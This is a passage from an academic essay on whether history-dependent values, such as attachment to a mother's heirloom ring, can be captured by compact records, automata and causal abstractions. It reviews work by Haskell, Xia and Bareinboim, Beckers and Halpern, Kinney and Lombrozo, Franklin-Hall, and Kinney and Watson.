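The fourth row has 11 states, not 20, because a ring that nobody has moved must be in its original drawer. A ring that somebody has moved can be in any of the ten drawers, including the original one if it has been put back. The next row has 200 states because the ring has one possible drawer after no moves, nine after one move, and ten after each number of moves from 2 to 20.

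How a record grows with the number of steps, T, is a better measure of its economy than its size at step 20. Three of the records never grow, the record that counts moves grows in proportion to T, and the other two grow exponentially. The number of rings also affects the records differently. With twenty rings and twenty drawers, there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ arrangements, but the owner of one ring needs only 20 states, or 21 if she also cares whether it has ever moved.

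The last column shows that a record can be small even when the number of possible states is huge. A log of every swap takes 111 bits, which is less than a line of text, but a table with a utility for every possible log would be impossible to write, as would a plan listing what to do in each case. A short rule that calculates the utility from the log avoids the table. Thiébaux and colleagues discuss planning methods that use this idea, storing rewards and probabilities in a compact form such as a decision tree instead of listing every state.

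Relations between people multiply in the same way. Take a single yes-or-no relation, such as whether one person has ever lied to another. Among ten people there are 90 ordered pairs, since Anna may have lied to Ben without Ben having lied to Anna, so the record needs 90 bits. These have about 1.2 × 10²⁷ combinations. If the model must also record whether the liar has since apologised, 180 bits are enough. A utility function that simply adds up a score for each pair needs at most 90 scores for the original relation, but one in which every combination matters in its own way would need an entry for each. (If the value treats everybody alike, the lifted models described earlier can often work with counts instead.)

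Automata grow in a different way, because their size can increase much faster than the length of the condition they track. Suppose a robot earns a reward whenever the tenth most recent step contained a request. The condition is short, but the automaton has to store whether each of the last ten steps contained a request, because each will in turn become the tenth most recent. This takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, internal states.

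In the worst case, the automaton can be far larger. The translation first produces an automaton that can be in several states at once, and the number of these states can be exponential in the length of the formula. An ordinary automaton must then track which set of these states is active, and N states have 2ᴺ possible sets. The final size can therefore grow like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, where n is the length of the formula. This is 16 when n is 2, 65,536 when n is 4, and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ when n is 6.

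Brafman and colleagues report this double-exponential bound but say the automaton's size is manageable in most cases, citing experiments by Deian Tabakov and Moshe Vardi. A standard procedure can also shrink any such automaton to the smallest one that tracks the same condition. If the result is still huge, rewording the condition will not help, because tracking it requires distinguishing that many pasts. The report of manageable sizes is encouraging, but experience with robots and software is limited evidence about inheritance or friendship, where the conditions may be much less tidy.

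### The smallest record that is enough

An automaton can use the same internal state for two pasts exactly when every possible continuation leads to the same verdicts for both. If an owner cares only about where her ring is and whether anybody has moved it, a ring moved twice can share a state with one moved five times, provided they are in the same drawer, because no later event could make the difference between two and five moves matter to her.

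*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) extends this idea from yes-or-no conditions to preferences in general. In each of a finite number of periods, a decision maker observes a physical state, such as the weather or the economy, and chooses how much to consume. Her preferences can depend on everything she has observed and consumed so far. She ranks whole life paths, each consisting of a history followed by a plan, so she can compare the same plan after a traumatic past and after a happy one.

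Haskell merges two histories of equal length if they meet all of these conditions:

- They end in the same physical state.
- For every plan she could follow next, she is indifferent between following it after one history and following it after the other.
- If we extend both histories by the same consumption and the same next physical state, the extended histories also merge.

The last condition lets us update the record without going back to the original history. For example, a woman might get used to whatever she spends. Her habit level starts at 0, and after each month it becomes the average of its old value and that month's spending. If she spends 8 and then 4, her habit level goes to 4 and stays there. If she spends 4 and then 6, it goes to 2 and then to 4. If the past affects her preferences only through her habit level, and the physical state is the same in both cases, the two histories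 merge and the record contains just the number 4. Whatever she spends next month, her new level will be the same after either history.

Haskell proves that, under certain axioms, the merged record is enough to evaluate any plan recursively. Write x for the record together with the physical state, c for present consumption, f for the whole plan, and V for the list of utilities that the rest of the plan would have in each possible next state. The utility of the plan is then

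U(x, f) = W(x, c, M(x, V)).

The function M reduces the uncertain future utilities to one number, taking account of the decision maker's attitude to risk. W then combines this number with present consumption. Any other record that supports this kind of evaluation must make every distinction between histories that Haskell's makes. Haskell also shows that, under some technical conditions, a policy based only on the merged record can be as good as any policy that uses the full history, provided the decision maker's options also depend only on that record. If a past bankruptcy limits what she can now buy, the model must include the bankruptcy even if she doesn't care about it.

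The axioms exclude some of the values that make history hard to capture. One axiom requires that a person can rank any two life paths, so it rules out goods that cannot be ranked against each other. Another requires continuity, which means that tiny changes in consumption cannot make her preferences jump. Someone who takes pride in never having drunk alcohol violates continuity, because for her the difference between nothing and the smallest sip is large.

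Another axiom, dynamic consistency, requires that if someone will prefer one plan to another tomorrow whatever happens in the meantime, she already prefers it today, with today's consumption held fixed. People who respect things may break this rule. In the earlier violin example, someone refuses to smash one violin now even to prevent herself from smashing two later. Looking ahead today, she would rather smash one tomorrow than two the day after, but when tomorrow comes she will refuse.

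The remaining axioms are more technical. The person's preferences in the last period must agree with a given utility for complete histories. She must prefer more consumption now if all future utilities stay the same, and the amount she consumes now must not affect how she ranks risky futures with given utilities. Haskell also assumes that for every risky future, some available certain future is just as good to the person. None of these assumptions is unusual in economics, but they are strong assumptions to make about a person's attachment to a ring or a friend.

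Two features of the model limit how much it can compress. The decision maker chooses only her consumption, while the physical state changes independently of her. Haskell also never merges different physical states. For example, an owner might care only about where one of the ten rings is and whether it has ever moved. If the physical state is the arrangement of all ten rings, her record has 10! + 9!, or 3,991,680, possible values. If the physical state is only the location of her ring, the record has 11. The theorem gives the smallest addition to a description of the present, but the modeller must first choose an economical description.

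The smallest record may also be large. If every detail of the past affects how the decision maker evaluates some plan, no two histories can be merged and the record is the full history. Haskell says only that the record is low-dimensional or otherwise well structured in tractable cases. The theorem also takes as given her preferences and a utility function that represents them, so it merges histories using preferences that the reductionist may have hoped to derive.

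A machine can also learn by trial and error what to record about its past. In *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (Kar, Chandak and colleagues, 2026), an agent keeps a running summary of its past with a fixed number of possible values. The algorithm gradually adjusts the rules for updating the summary and choosing actions to increase the total reward. Several earlier methods instead train the summary to predict what the agent will observe next. In tests on five tasks, the new algorithm did better than two such methods with summaries of comparable size. Kar and colleagues prove that the algorithm tends towards a point where small adjustments bring no further improvement. The summary it finds may be neither the smallest possible nor fully sufficient.

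For values about history, it matters whether a summary of the past is trained to predict observations or to earn rewards. If a forged deed no longer affects anything that anyone can observe, prediction alone doesn't require the summary to record the forgery. A summary trained for reward can record it, but only if the rewards in training depended on whether the deed was genuine. Someone must therefore have access to the history during training, even if the agent later needs only a single bit.

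### Values with no small record

Some values need a record that can grow without limit. Suppose two sisters want to have given each other the same number of presents. If one has given n more than the other, the other must give exactly n in return to restore equality. An automaton that tracks this condition needs a different internal state for each value of n, so no finite automaton can track it indefinitely. The logic that Brafman and colleagues use can express only conditions that finite automata can track, so it cannot express this one.

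In practice, this is not a serious problem. The sisters need only the difference between the two totals, which fits in 21 bits even after a million presents. A modeller who wants a finite automaton can cap the difference at a number that nobody will reach in a lifetime. The same is true of running totals and averages, if fixed precision is enough.

A wish never to repeat something is harder to compress. Suppose a couple want to spend every anniversary in a new place. After fifty anniversaries, with 1,000 places to choose from, there are about 10⁸⁵ possible sets of places they have already visited. Each set needs its own state, because for any two sets, some place would be a repeat after one but not after the other. A planning method that has to visit every state separately would therefore be useless here. But the value is easy to encode, because the rule fits in one sentence, and a list of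 fifty places takes only 500 bits and lets the couple check a new place in seconds.

The values that are hardest to encode have neither a short record nor a short rule. Suppose someone classifies each of the 1.8 × 10³³ histories of the ten rings as good or bad, with no pattern. There are 2ᴺ ways to classify N histories, but fewer than 2ᵇ descriptions shorter than b bits. So almost all classifications, and in this sense almost all mathematically possible values, have no description much shorter than N bits, whatever variables we use.

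This has little bearing on human values, because nobody could hold such a value. A person's brain cannot store 10³³ separate verdicts, so her judgements about the rings must come from something much more compact than a table. However, a compact way of judging may still need a long record. A widow who looks back on her marriage may find that a late reconciliation changes what an early quarrel meant, and that a remark she hardly noticed at the time now matters most. One brain can make this judgement, but a few running totals probably would not have preserved what it depends on.

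Jonathan Dancy's particularism makes this worse, because if the facts that matter are open-ended, nobody can list in advance what the record should contain. If a model kept only the ring's location and whether anybody had moved it, nobody could later learn from it that the ring spent a year in a pawnshop. The safest policy is to keep a full log and calculate smaller variables from it as they become relevant. The log takes 111 bits for ten rings in ten drawers, but nobody can keep a full log of a marriage or of the world.

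The objection that history needs too many variables therefore rules out a table of all histories, but it is weak against most of the historical values that people can state as a rule, such as wanting an honest title, a kept promise or the ring that never left its drawer. It remains strong for someone who cares about the past in ways she cannot specify until she sees the details, because any record short enough to be practical may leave out something she would have cared about.

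## What the added variables do to a causal abstraction

A one-bit record of the past takes little storage, but it can still conflict with the purpose of a coarse model, which is to leave things out. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2024) describes a nutrition study that records a customer's restaurant, dish and body mass index, and the carbohydrate, fat and protein in the dish. A researcher might drop the restaurant and replace the three nutrients with calories, counting 4 for each gram of carbohydrate or protein and 9 for each gram of fat. Five grams of carbohydrate and five grams of protein then both count as 20 calories. If the nutrients affect body mass only through calories, she loses nothing she needs and has three variables instead of six.

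A modeller who leaves out every difference that has no effects will leave out some that sentimental value depends on. For example, nothing that a scale or a jeweller can measure depends on which of two identical rings belonged to the owner's mother, so the model will not include that difference.

### The abstract invariance condition

Xia and Bareinboim build a coarse model in two steps. First, they sort the detailed variables into groups, one for each coarse variable, and may leave some variables out. Then, within each group, they merge the combinations of values they want to treat as the same. Merging is safe when it meets the abstract invariance condition, which requires situations that merge into one coarse value to have the same effects, as far as the coarse model can represent those effects.

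Let v and w be two detailed states, u the outside factors, and τ the translation from detailed to coarse values. Let f(v, u) be the values that the equations for one group give when the other variables are as in v. The condition is that whenever τ(v) = τ(w),

τ(f(v, u)) = τ(f(w, u))

for every group and every u.

Xia and Bareinboim illustrate it with a version of Spirtes and Scheines's cholesterol example. The risk of heart disease is 90% if LDL is high and HDL is low, and 10% otherwise.

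| HDL | LDL | Risk | Sum (HDL + LDL) | Difference (LDL − HDL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (low) | 0 (low) | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 (high) | 0 (low) | 10% | 1 | −1 |
| 0 (low) | 1 (high) | 90% | 1 | 1 |
| 1 (high) | 1 (high) | 10% | 2 | 0 |

The sum fails the condition, because a sum of 1 covers one situation with a 10% risk and another with a 90% risk. The difference meets it, because the two situations with a difference of 0 have the same risk. We could even merge all three situations with a 10% risk, which would leave a single yes-or-no variable.

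A coarse model is exact if it agrees with the detailed one about observations, interventions and what would have happened otherwise. Xia and Bareinboim prove that such a model exists if and only if the detailed model, or another that agrees with it on all three, meets the condition.

This doesn't guarantee that a particular coarse model is the right one. In another of their examples, a cancer drug comes in two doses and helps only wealthy patients, who are also more likely to take both. Of the patients who take both doses, 85% recover, but if doctors gave both doses to everybody, only 50% would. A coarse model can match every observed frequency and still put the effect of treatment at 85%. Similarly, if the family has always kept its heirlooms in the left drawer, "in the left drawer" matches "belonged to her mother" in every observation, but moving a shop-bought ring there doesn't make it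 an heirloom.

### A difference with no effects

Suppose each of the two rings can be in either drawer, and the owner is about to give away whatever is in the left drawer. Each ring is worth 300 euros as scrap. Her utility is 100 if she still has her mother's ring afterwards and 0 if she doesn't.

| Arrangement | Rings in left drawer | Scrap price of left drawer | Owner's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
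| Both rings on the right | 0 | 0 euros | 100 |
| Shop-bought ring on the left, mother's on the right | 1 | 300 euros | 100 |
| Mother's ring on the left, shop-bought on the right | 1 | 300 euros | 0 |
| Both rings on the left | 2 | 600 euros | 0 |

If the scrap price is the only outcome in the model, we can replace the four arrangements with the number of rings in the left drawer. The two arrangements with one ring in each drawer merge, and the condition holds because both give a price of 300 euros. In the coarse model, swapping the rings changes nothing. The condition doesn't require this merger, only permits it, but anyone looking for the smallest adequate model would make it.

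If the modeller adds the owner's utility as a second outcome, the merger fails for the same reason that the sum of HDL and LDL fails: one ring in the left drawer can mean a utility of 100 or 0. The modeller has to separate the two merged arrangements again, which restores all four. The utility variable has no effects of its own, but the difference between the rings now matters because the coarse model must get the utility right.

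The modeller could instead leave out the arrangement and let the outside factors determine the utility directly. The resulting model can be exact, but it treats a swap only as something that happens to the owner, so it cannot represent her swapping the rings back.

Adding utility makes the abstraction depend on whose utility is added. Suppose each drawer holds one ring, and the owner gives away the left one on Tuesday. Her sister doesn't care which ring goes, but hates anybody touching their mother's things, so her utility is 100 if nobody swapped the rings overnight and 0 if somebody did.

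| Mother's ring on Monday | Swap overnight | Scrap price | Owner's utility | Sister's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | No | 300 euros | 0 | 100 |
| Left | Yes | 300 euros | 100 | 0 |
| Right | No | 300 euros | 100 | 100 |
| Right | Yes | 300 euros | 0 | 0 |

A scrap dealer can merge all four histories. The owner can merge the first with the fourth and the second with the third, while her sister can merge the first with the third and the second with the fourth. A model that serves both sisters therefore cannot merge any of them.

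A reductionist can fairly reply that all abstraction is relative to somebody's interests. Beckers and Halpern say that what counts as an inessential difference is "to some extent in the eye of the beholder". A cardiologist and a tax inspector would also simplify the same patient's records differently. However, the cardiologist can discover by experiment which differences affect the heart, whereas no experiment on the rings will show which of them matters. The modeller has to get that from the owner, so causal abstraction can't tell her which historical facts to keep until she already has a utility function. (How far utility should guide the choice of variables is a question about the encoding.)

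Real swaps also tend to leave traces, such as a fingerprint or the memory of whoever made the swap. As with the forged deed, these traces are a causal reason to record the swap in a model only while they last.

### Separate groups and overlapping pasts

Beckers and Halpern expect constructive abstraction to be the most useful kind in practice. The modeller divides the detailed variables into separate groups and calculates each coarse variable from its own group alone, so no detailed variable can contribute to two coarse variables. A spare group can hold detailed variables that the coarse model leaves out. Every intervention on the coarse variables must also correspond to an intervention on the detailed ones.

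Variables for the past easily break this rule. Suppose the detailed model records whether the mother's ring is in the left or right drawer on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. The modeller wants one coarse variable for the whole sequence, because the owner cares about it, and another for Wednesday's drawer, because the owner will look there. Wednesday's drawer then contributes to both. The sequence has 8 possible values and Wednesday's drawer has 2, but half of the 16 combinations are contradictory, such as "left on all three days" with "right on Wednesday". If the modeller also adds separate variables for Monday and Tuesday, only 8 of the 64 combinations are possible. The variables can no longer be set independently, which was also the problem with the gap between Anna's and Ben's savings.

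Beckers and Halpern illustrate the effect of overlapping variables with a grid of 100 by 100 black or white pixels. One coarse variable counts the black pixels in the upper half, and another counts those in the left half. The two halves share 2,500 pixels, so the counts can't differ by more than 2,500. The two counts still form an abstraction in a weaker sense, but we can only set them together, because no intervention on the pixels corresponds to setting one count and leaving the other free. A single count of the black pixels in the two halves combined avoids the problem.

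Similarly, the modeller could keep just the whole sequence and work out Wednesday's drawer from it. Or she could cut the past into pieces that don't overlap, such as "Monday and Tuesday" and "Wednesday", which is enough if the model needs the past only once. But if the owner cares on both Wednesday and Thursday about everything that has happened so far, the two pasts share most of their days however the modeller cuts them. Xia and Bareinboim also require that no group be both a cause and an effect of something outside it. This rules out putting Monday and Wednesday in one group and Tuesday in another, since Monday's drawer affects Tuesday's, which affects Wednesday's.

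A physical record can remove the overlap. Suppose a housekeeper writes in a logbook every time somebody moves the ring. The ink has its own variables, so the modeller can calculate the logbook's contents from the ink and the ring's location from the ring. The two groups of variables don't overlap, and every combination is possible, including a blank logbook alongside a ring that somebody has moved ten times.

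That last combination is also the weakness of this solution, because a constructive abstraction must allow the logbook's contents to be set independently, which means altering the ink without altering the past. If the owner's utility in the model depends on the logbook, tearing out a page gives the same utility as never having moved the ring. The modeller could exclude forgery from the list of interventions, so that the logbook always matches the past, but the abstraction would then no longer be constructive. A logbook solves the problem completely only if the record itself is what matters. If the law made entries in a land register final, for example, ownership would depend on the register and not on the sales behind it.

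The automata that track conditions on the past serve as records that exist only in the model. An automaton's state has its own equation, so formally it can have its own group. But setting that state from outside would change the record without changing the events, and nothing anyone does to the ring corresponds to this.

### Accepting some error

Exact abstraction may be too much to ask. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, maintain that high-level models in science are generally only approximate. The ideal gas law, for instance, is not quite true of any real gas. If intervening first and translating first give different results, they take the distance between the results as the error for that intervention in those circumstances. There are several ways to combine these errors into one figure:

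- the largest error in any circumstances;
- the average error, weighted by how probable the circumstances are;
- the probability that the error is at least some chosen size.

For each of these, they take the intervention with the worst result. They also offer a version that averages over the different ways of carrying out a coarse intervention. Someone who sets a thermostat to 70°F can usually ignore the possibility that the heater will reach that average by overheating one corner of the room and leaving the rest freezing.

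The distance depends on what the researcher cares about. In the example, each feature has a weight, and a researcher who isn't interested in a feature can set its weight to zero. Merging the rings adds nothing to the distance if their identity has zero weight, but it is a bad approximation if their identity has a large weight.

Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2023), in *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*, point out that judging models by consistency alone favors those that contain little information. In their example, a laboratory wants to simplify its model of smoking and lung cancer. A coarse model with two variables has a consistency error of about 0.385. A model with only one variable is useless, but its error is zero because it contains no causal relationship that could be wrong.

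They therefore add measures of lost information. One of these translates a detailed intervention into coarse terms, applies the coarse model, translates the answer back into detail, and compares it with the detailed model's answer. If several detailed states match one coarse state, the translation back divides the probability equally between them. For the rings, this gives the mother's ring a 50% chance of being in each drawer, although the detailed model puts it in one. With base-2 logarithms, the distance between these two answers is about 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the measure detects a loss that consistency misses. But it would give the same figure for two identical screws in a door hinge, because it measures how much information the merger destroys, not whether anybody wanted that information.

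*Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* keeps the merged values and works out what the coarse model can still predict. In its main example, two insurers sell two cheap plans and an expensive one. Claims succeed 90% of the time under cheap plan 1 and only 10% of the time under cheap plan 2. A data scientist merges both into "cheap", which violates the abstract invariance condition. The first insurer sells plan 1 four times as often as plan 2, so claims under its cheap plans succeed 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74% of the time. The second insurer has the opposite mix, so its rate is 26%. Leaving out a distinction can therefore make the remaining causal structure more complicated. Here, the coarse model needs a new arrow from the insurer to the outcome of the claim, although in the detailed model the insurer affects the outcome only through the plan.

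The 74% is correct as an average, but each customer's chance is either 90% or 10%, depending on a fact that the coarse model omits. The ring example can be modeled in the same way. Suppose the mother's ring was in the left drawer on Monday, and there is a 10% chance that somebody swapped the rings overnight. The owner's expected utility is 10 if she gives away the ring on the left and 90 if she gives away the one on the right. The coarse model correctly ranks the second option higher, but there is still a 10% chance that she will lose her mother's ring by choosing it, which she might have prevented by asking the housekeeper.

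The same paper tests the method on coloured pictures of handwritten digits. An earlier method reproduced the effects of interventions fairly well when it summarised each picture with 16 numbers, but failed when it used only one bit. The new method generated good pictures even from one bit, by sampling the missing details according to their probabilities. The results are plausible pictures of the right kind, which is enough for estimating a causal effect, but the method can't recover the particular picture it was given.

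### Average error and a single ring

Suppose we measure a model's error as the difference between the owner's predicted and actual utility. Consider two coarse models in 1,000 equally probable circumstances. Model A is always wrong by 0.1. Model B is right in 999 cases, but in the remaining case it misidentifies the mother's ring as the other one.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 0.1 | 0.1 |
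| Largest error | 0.1 | 100 |
| Probability of an error of at least 50 | 0 | 0.1% |

If the average error is at most α for every available action, the coarse model overrates the action it recommends by at most α and underrates the best action by at most α. The owner's expected loss from following the model is therefore at most 2α, or 0.2 for either model. She presumably already accepts risks of this size, for example when she wears the ring outdoors.

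But the bound covers only one decision. Suppose she relies on Model B for 1,000 separate decisions, each with a 0.1% chance of confusing the rings. The chance that she loses her mother's ring at some point is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the ring were replaceable, she would have to buy one new ring on average, which might be worth it for a simple model. But her mother's ring can't be replaced, so a single mistake loses it permanently, however many other decisions are right.

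The average is also less reassuring if the losses fall on different people. A storage company that mixes up the heirloom of one customer in a thousand has a tiny average error per customer, but that one customer bears all of it. Zennaro and colleagues make a related point about fairness. Their measures compare probabilities for whole populations, so two models can send the same proportion of patients for further tests but choose different patients. Matching proportions may be enough for a hospital manager, but not for Anna, because she made her promise to Ben in particular.

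Using the largest error would protect the ring, but it would rate a model that confuses the two rings once the same as a model that confuses them every day, because both have a largest error of 100. For irreplaceable things, the probability of a large error is probably the most useful of the three measures, if we set the threshold in terms of the owner's utility and count the risk over her lifetime instead of over one decision.

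### How people choose what to leave out

People also simplify their causal models, and psychologists have tested whether they do so with a purpose in mind. Kinney and Lombrozo, in *Building compressed causal models of the world*, propose that people prefer the most compressed model available unless compression costs them information they can use. They measure the information lost as the number of bits by which the coarse causes tell us less about an effect than the detailed causes do, on average over possible interventions. The value of that information is a separate quantity:

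value of lost information = average utility of the best choice given the details − average utility of the best choice given only the coarse variables.

If the owner knows the details of the overnight swap, she can always keep the right ring, for a utility of 100. Without them, she can get at most 90, so the lost information is worth 10 to her, though it is worth nothing to the scrap dealer. The value of lost information equals the number of bits lost only for someone whose sole aim is to predict the effect and whose accuracy is scored in a suitable way.

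In the first experiment, participants read about an invented insect. In the story, 70% of larvae in a warm, dry tank developed blue wings, compared with 1% of those in a cold tank. In a warm, humid tank, 70%, 85% or 98% did, depending on the participant's assigned group. Participants then rated, from −3 to 3, how good it would be to include various statements in a summary. These included a short statement, that a warm tank causes blue wings, and a detailed one, that a warm, humid tank does. Other participants read equivalent stories about mushrooms or rocks.

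In the fourth experiment, participants had to stock a pharmacy with every medicine that relieved headaches in at least 50% of patients, or in at least 80%. One type of an invented ingredient worked for 85% or 98% of patients, and another type worked for 70%. Both types met the lower threshold but only the first met the higher one, so the difference between them affected the decision only when the threshold was 80%.

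The table gives the effect sizes as η², which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that the difference between statements explains.

| Experiment | Participants | What varied | Which statement had higher ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 450 | Information lost: 0, 0.01 or 0.06 bits | Short at 0 (0.025); no significant difference at 0.01; detailed at 0.06 (0.058) |
| 2 | 483 | Information lost: 0, 0.04 or 0.11 bits, with the short statement rated first | Short at 0 (0.044); detailed at 0.04 (0.036) and 0.11 (0.179) |
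| 3 | 458 | Three sets of results, losing 0, 0.06 and 0 bits | Short (0.019), detailed (0.120) and short (0.032) |
| 4 | 372 | Whether the lost detail affected a decision | No significant difference if it didn't (0.001); detailed if it did (0.175) |

The third experiment ruled out a rival explanation, that people favour whichever cause makes the biggest difference to the probability of the effect. In a fifth experiment, 400 participants wrote their own summaries of what they had learned about the medicines or training programmes. They wrote more compressed summaries when the detail didn't affect their decision, and were more likely to single out the better type when it did. This makes it less likely that the earlier results only reflected what people consider polite or helpful to tell a colleague.

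The evidence that usefulness matters is fairly strong, but the preference for short statements as such is weaker. When the detail made no difference, only 36% of participants in the first experiment and 39% in the second rated the short statement higher than the detailed one. The fourth experiment excluded 408 people for failing comprehension checks, more than it kept, although Kinney and Lombrozo report similar patterns when they include everyone.

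These results fit the idea that an abstraction should keep whatever matters to its user. But each detail that participants could drop was a possible cause of something measurable, such as blue wings or fewer headaches. None of the five experiments tested whether people keep track of a difference that has no effects and matters only for its own sake, like the difference between the rings. Kinney and Lombrozo cite Bechlivanidis and colleagues (2017), who found that people prefer concrete explanations of single events even when the extra detail doesn't help to predict anything. Kinney and Lombrozo regard explaining a single event as a different task from finding general patterns, and they study only the patterns. An owner thinking about what happened to her mother's ring is closer to explaining a single event, so she may want to keep far more detail than their experiments suggest.

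## Choosing the encoding and testing that it is not empty

A modeller of the owner's attachment has to choose which details of the past to keep, and the owner's existing judgements may not be enough to decide this. Suppose she treasures her mother's ring but cares nothing for the shop-bought one or for a ring that her mother returned to the shop after a day. The modeller wants a variable that will also cover two things the owner hasn't judged yet.

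| Object | Her mother wore it | Her mother gave it to her | The owner treasures it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her mother's ring | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The shop-bought ring | No | No | No |
| The ring her mother returned | No | No | No |
| A brooch her mother left in a drawer | Yes | No | ? |
| A bracelet her mother bought for her | No | Yes | ? |

Four encodings fit all three judgements: "her mother wore it", "her mother gave it to her", "both", and "at least one of the two". Each gives a different pair of answers for the brooch and the bracelet, and together they cover all four possible pairs. We therefore can't use her judgements so far to predict the new cases unless we have some reason to prefer one encoding.

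Adding facts makes the problem worse. With n yes-or-no facts there are 2ⁿ kinds of object, and if the owner has judged k of them, 2^(2ⁿ − k) yes-or-no encodings fit her judgements. In the table, n is 2, and k is also 2 because the two rings she doesn't care about are of the same kind, so 4 encodings fit. With five facts and 20 kinds judged, 4,096 fit.

### Does the choice express a value?

One can argue from such cases that the right encoding is itself a matter of value.

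1. Several encodings fit every case the owner has judged.
2. They disagree about cases she hasn't judged.
3. The causal facts don't choose between them, just as no experiment on the two rings will show which of them matters.
4. So whoever chooses an encoding takes a position on what is worth treasuring.

The third premise is the weak point, because the owner is part of the world too. How she would react to learning where the brooch came from is a causal fact about her that we can discover by asking. If we include such facts, they may well be enough to decide which encoding is right. If so, the argument shows only that the right encoding for her depends on her values, which reductionists never denied.

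It has more force when nobody asks her, because the modeller's own idea of a proper heirloom then fills the gap. It also has force when she has no settled answer. She might feel nothing for the brooch today and treasure it next week, after finding a photograph of her mother wearing it. A modeller who decides which of these reactions counts is doing more than reporting her values. (The rules for identifying Theseus's ship left a similar choice, since they agreed about minor repairs and disagreed about the rebuilt ship.)

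### Relevant facts and disguised verdicts

Choosing "her mother wore it" over "her mother gave it to her" means deciding which facts are relevant, but the variable doesn't record whether the owner treasures the object. A stranger with the family photographs could fill in "worn" for everything in the house without knowing what she treasures, but couldn't do the same for "precious". So her values can guide the choice of variables, and the encoding can still pass the test of independence.

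Unfortunately, a long enough list of facts can do the same job as "precious". *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* (Franklin-Hall, 2016) shows how easily this happens. Franklin-Hall criticizes interventionism, the view that one variable causes another if some intervention on the first would change the second. In Woodward's version, anything that can take at least two values may serve as a variable. She asks whether interventionism can explain why some descriptions of a cause are better than others. In her main example, a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red sees a scarlet target and pecks. "The target was red" seems a better explanation than "the target was scarlet", and she considers three standards that might justify this preference.

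- *Proportionality* requires each value of the cause to go with exactly one value of the effect. A variable with the values "red" and "not red" passes, but so does one with the values "scarlet" and "cyan".
- *Exhaustivity* requires the variable to cover every way in which the effect could come about. This favours "red" over "scarlet". But the pigeon would also peck if somebody fed it, tickled its chin or stimulated its cerebellum, so a variable that lists all of these does better still.
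- *Stability* requires the relationship to hold under as many background conditions as possible. This counts against the long list, because colour works only in the light and the smell of food may need moving air. But we can write these conditions into the variable as well.

The resulting variable takes the same value in every complete circumstance in which the pigeon would peck and a second value in all others. It passes all three tests but is almost useless as an explanation.

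We could build the same kind of variable for the owner by listing every complete situation in which she would treasure an object. Each entry would be purely factual, so a stranger could check it, but we would need her verdicts to know what to put on the list. A variable can therefore be stated in purely factual language and still fail the test of independence.

Franklin-Hall concludes that interventionists need a further limit on variables, and describes two kinds. A metaphysical limit would admit only variables that track "natural" properties, in David Lewis's sense. She is wary of this because philosophers might copy the list of natural properties from whatever scientists already use. A pragmatic limit would appeal to human interests or practices. For example, the philosopher John Campbell prefers variables that we can currently manipulate. Neither limit helps much with heirlooms, because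 no science has a variable for what this woman's mother wore and nobody can manipulate it now.

### Building variables from utilities

A different pragmatic approach starts from the agent's utilities. *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents* (Kinney and Watson, 2020) modifies causal feature learning, which Chalupka and colleagues developed to find coarse variables in detailed data. The original method merges two causes if each effect is equally probable under both, and merges two effects if they are as probable as each other whichever cause someone brings about. It does not take the agent's interests into account.

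Kinney and Watson use invented figures about smoking and age at death to illustrate the trouble. The last two columns give the expected utility of each habit for two agents. The first agent is theirs, and the second is a variation with the same utilities plus an extra 200 for smoking Marlboro, whatever her age at death.

| Habit | Under 50 | 50–69 | 70–89 | 90 or over | First agent | Second agent |
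|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marlboro | 2.6% | 25% | 69.8% | 2.6% | 1,772 | 1,972 |
| Another brand | 2.4% | 25% | 70.2% | 2.4% | 1,729 | 1,729 |
| No smoking | 0.1% | 5% | 94.8% | 0.1% | 1,947 | 1,947 |

The original method produces two results that hardly anyone choosing whether to smoke would want. It keeps the two kinds of smoker apart because 2.6% differs from 2.4%, and it merges dying before 50 with dying after 90 because these are equally probable in every row.

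Kinney and Watson's method, pragmatic causal feature learning, works as follows.

1. For each observed pair of a cause and an effect, record the agent's utility.
2. Estimate the average utility that goes with each cause.
3. Group together the causes that have the same average utility.
4. Group together two effects if the agent gives them the same utility whatever the cause.
5. Intervene once for each group of causes to find out which has the highest expected utility, and merge all the others.

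The third step saves experiments, since there may be far fewer groups than causes. Grouping by observation alone could give the wrong groups if a hidden factor influences both the cause and the effect. Kinney and Watson prove that such a factor makes the final grouping of causes wrong only for a set of probability distributions with measure zero, which roughly means that a randomly picked distribution would almost never be one of them.

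The two agents face the same causal facts and differ only in their utilities. Not smoking is best for the first agent, so the method merges Marlboro with the other brand to give the variable "smokes or doesn't". Marlboro is best for the second, so the method merges the other brand with not smoking to give "smokes Marlboro or doesn't".

In a simulation with 10,000 samples, the cause and the effect could each be −2, −1, 1 or 2. The original method merged causes −1 and 1, which had the same effects, and merged effects −2 and 2. The new method merged causes −2 and 2, which both had an expected utility of 2.25, and merged effects −1 and 1. It kept causes −1 and 1 apart because their expected utilities were 4.5 and 7.5.

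Kinney and Watson also reanalysed 13,140 weeks of wind and sea temperature records from the equatorial Pacific. The original method had found four wind patterns, including those behind El Niño and its cold counterpart, La Niña. When Kinney and Watson added an agent who strongly prefers a temperature near 26°C, their method found only one distinctive pattern, an extreme form of the westerly wind that brings El Niño, and treated the rest as much the same.

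They consider the objection that such a method only "regurgitates" what the agent cares about, and answer that scientific discovery always depends on goals. That is a fair defence of using goals to choose variables, but it doesn't show that the resulting variables contain anything beyond the agent's verdicts. The variables for effects don't, since the method merges outcomes exactly when the agent has already scored them equally. The method does add something for causes. At every age of death, the first agent would rather have smoked Marlboro than not have smoked at all, so we need the probabilities as well as her utilities to work out that not smoking is best for her.

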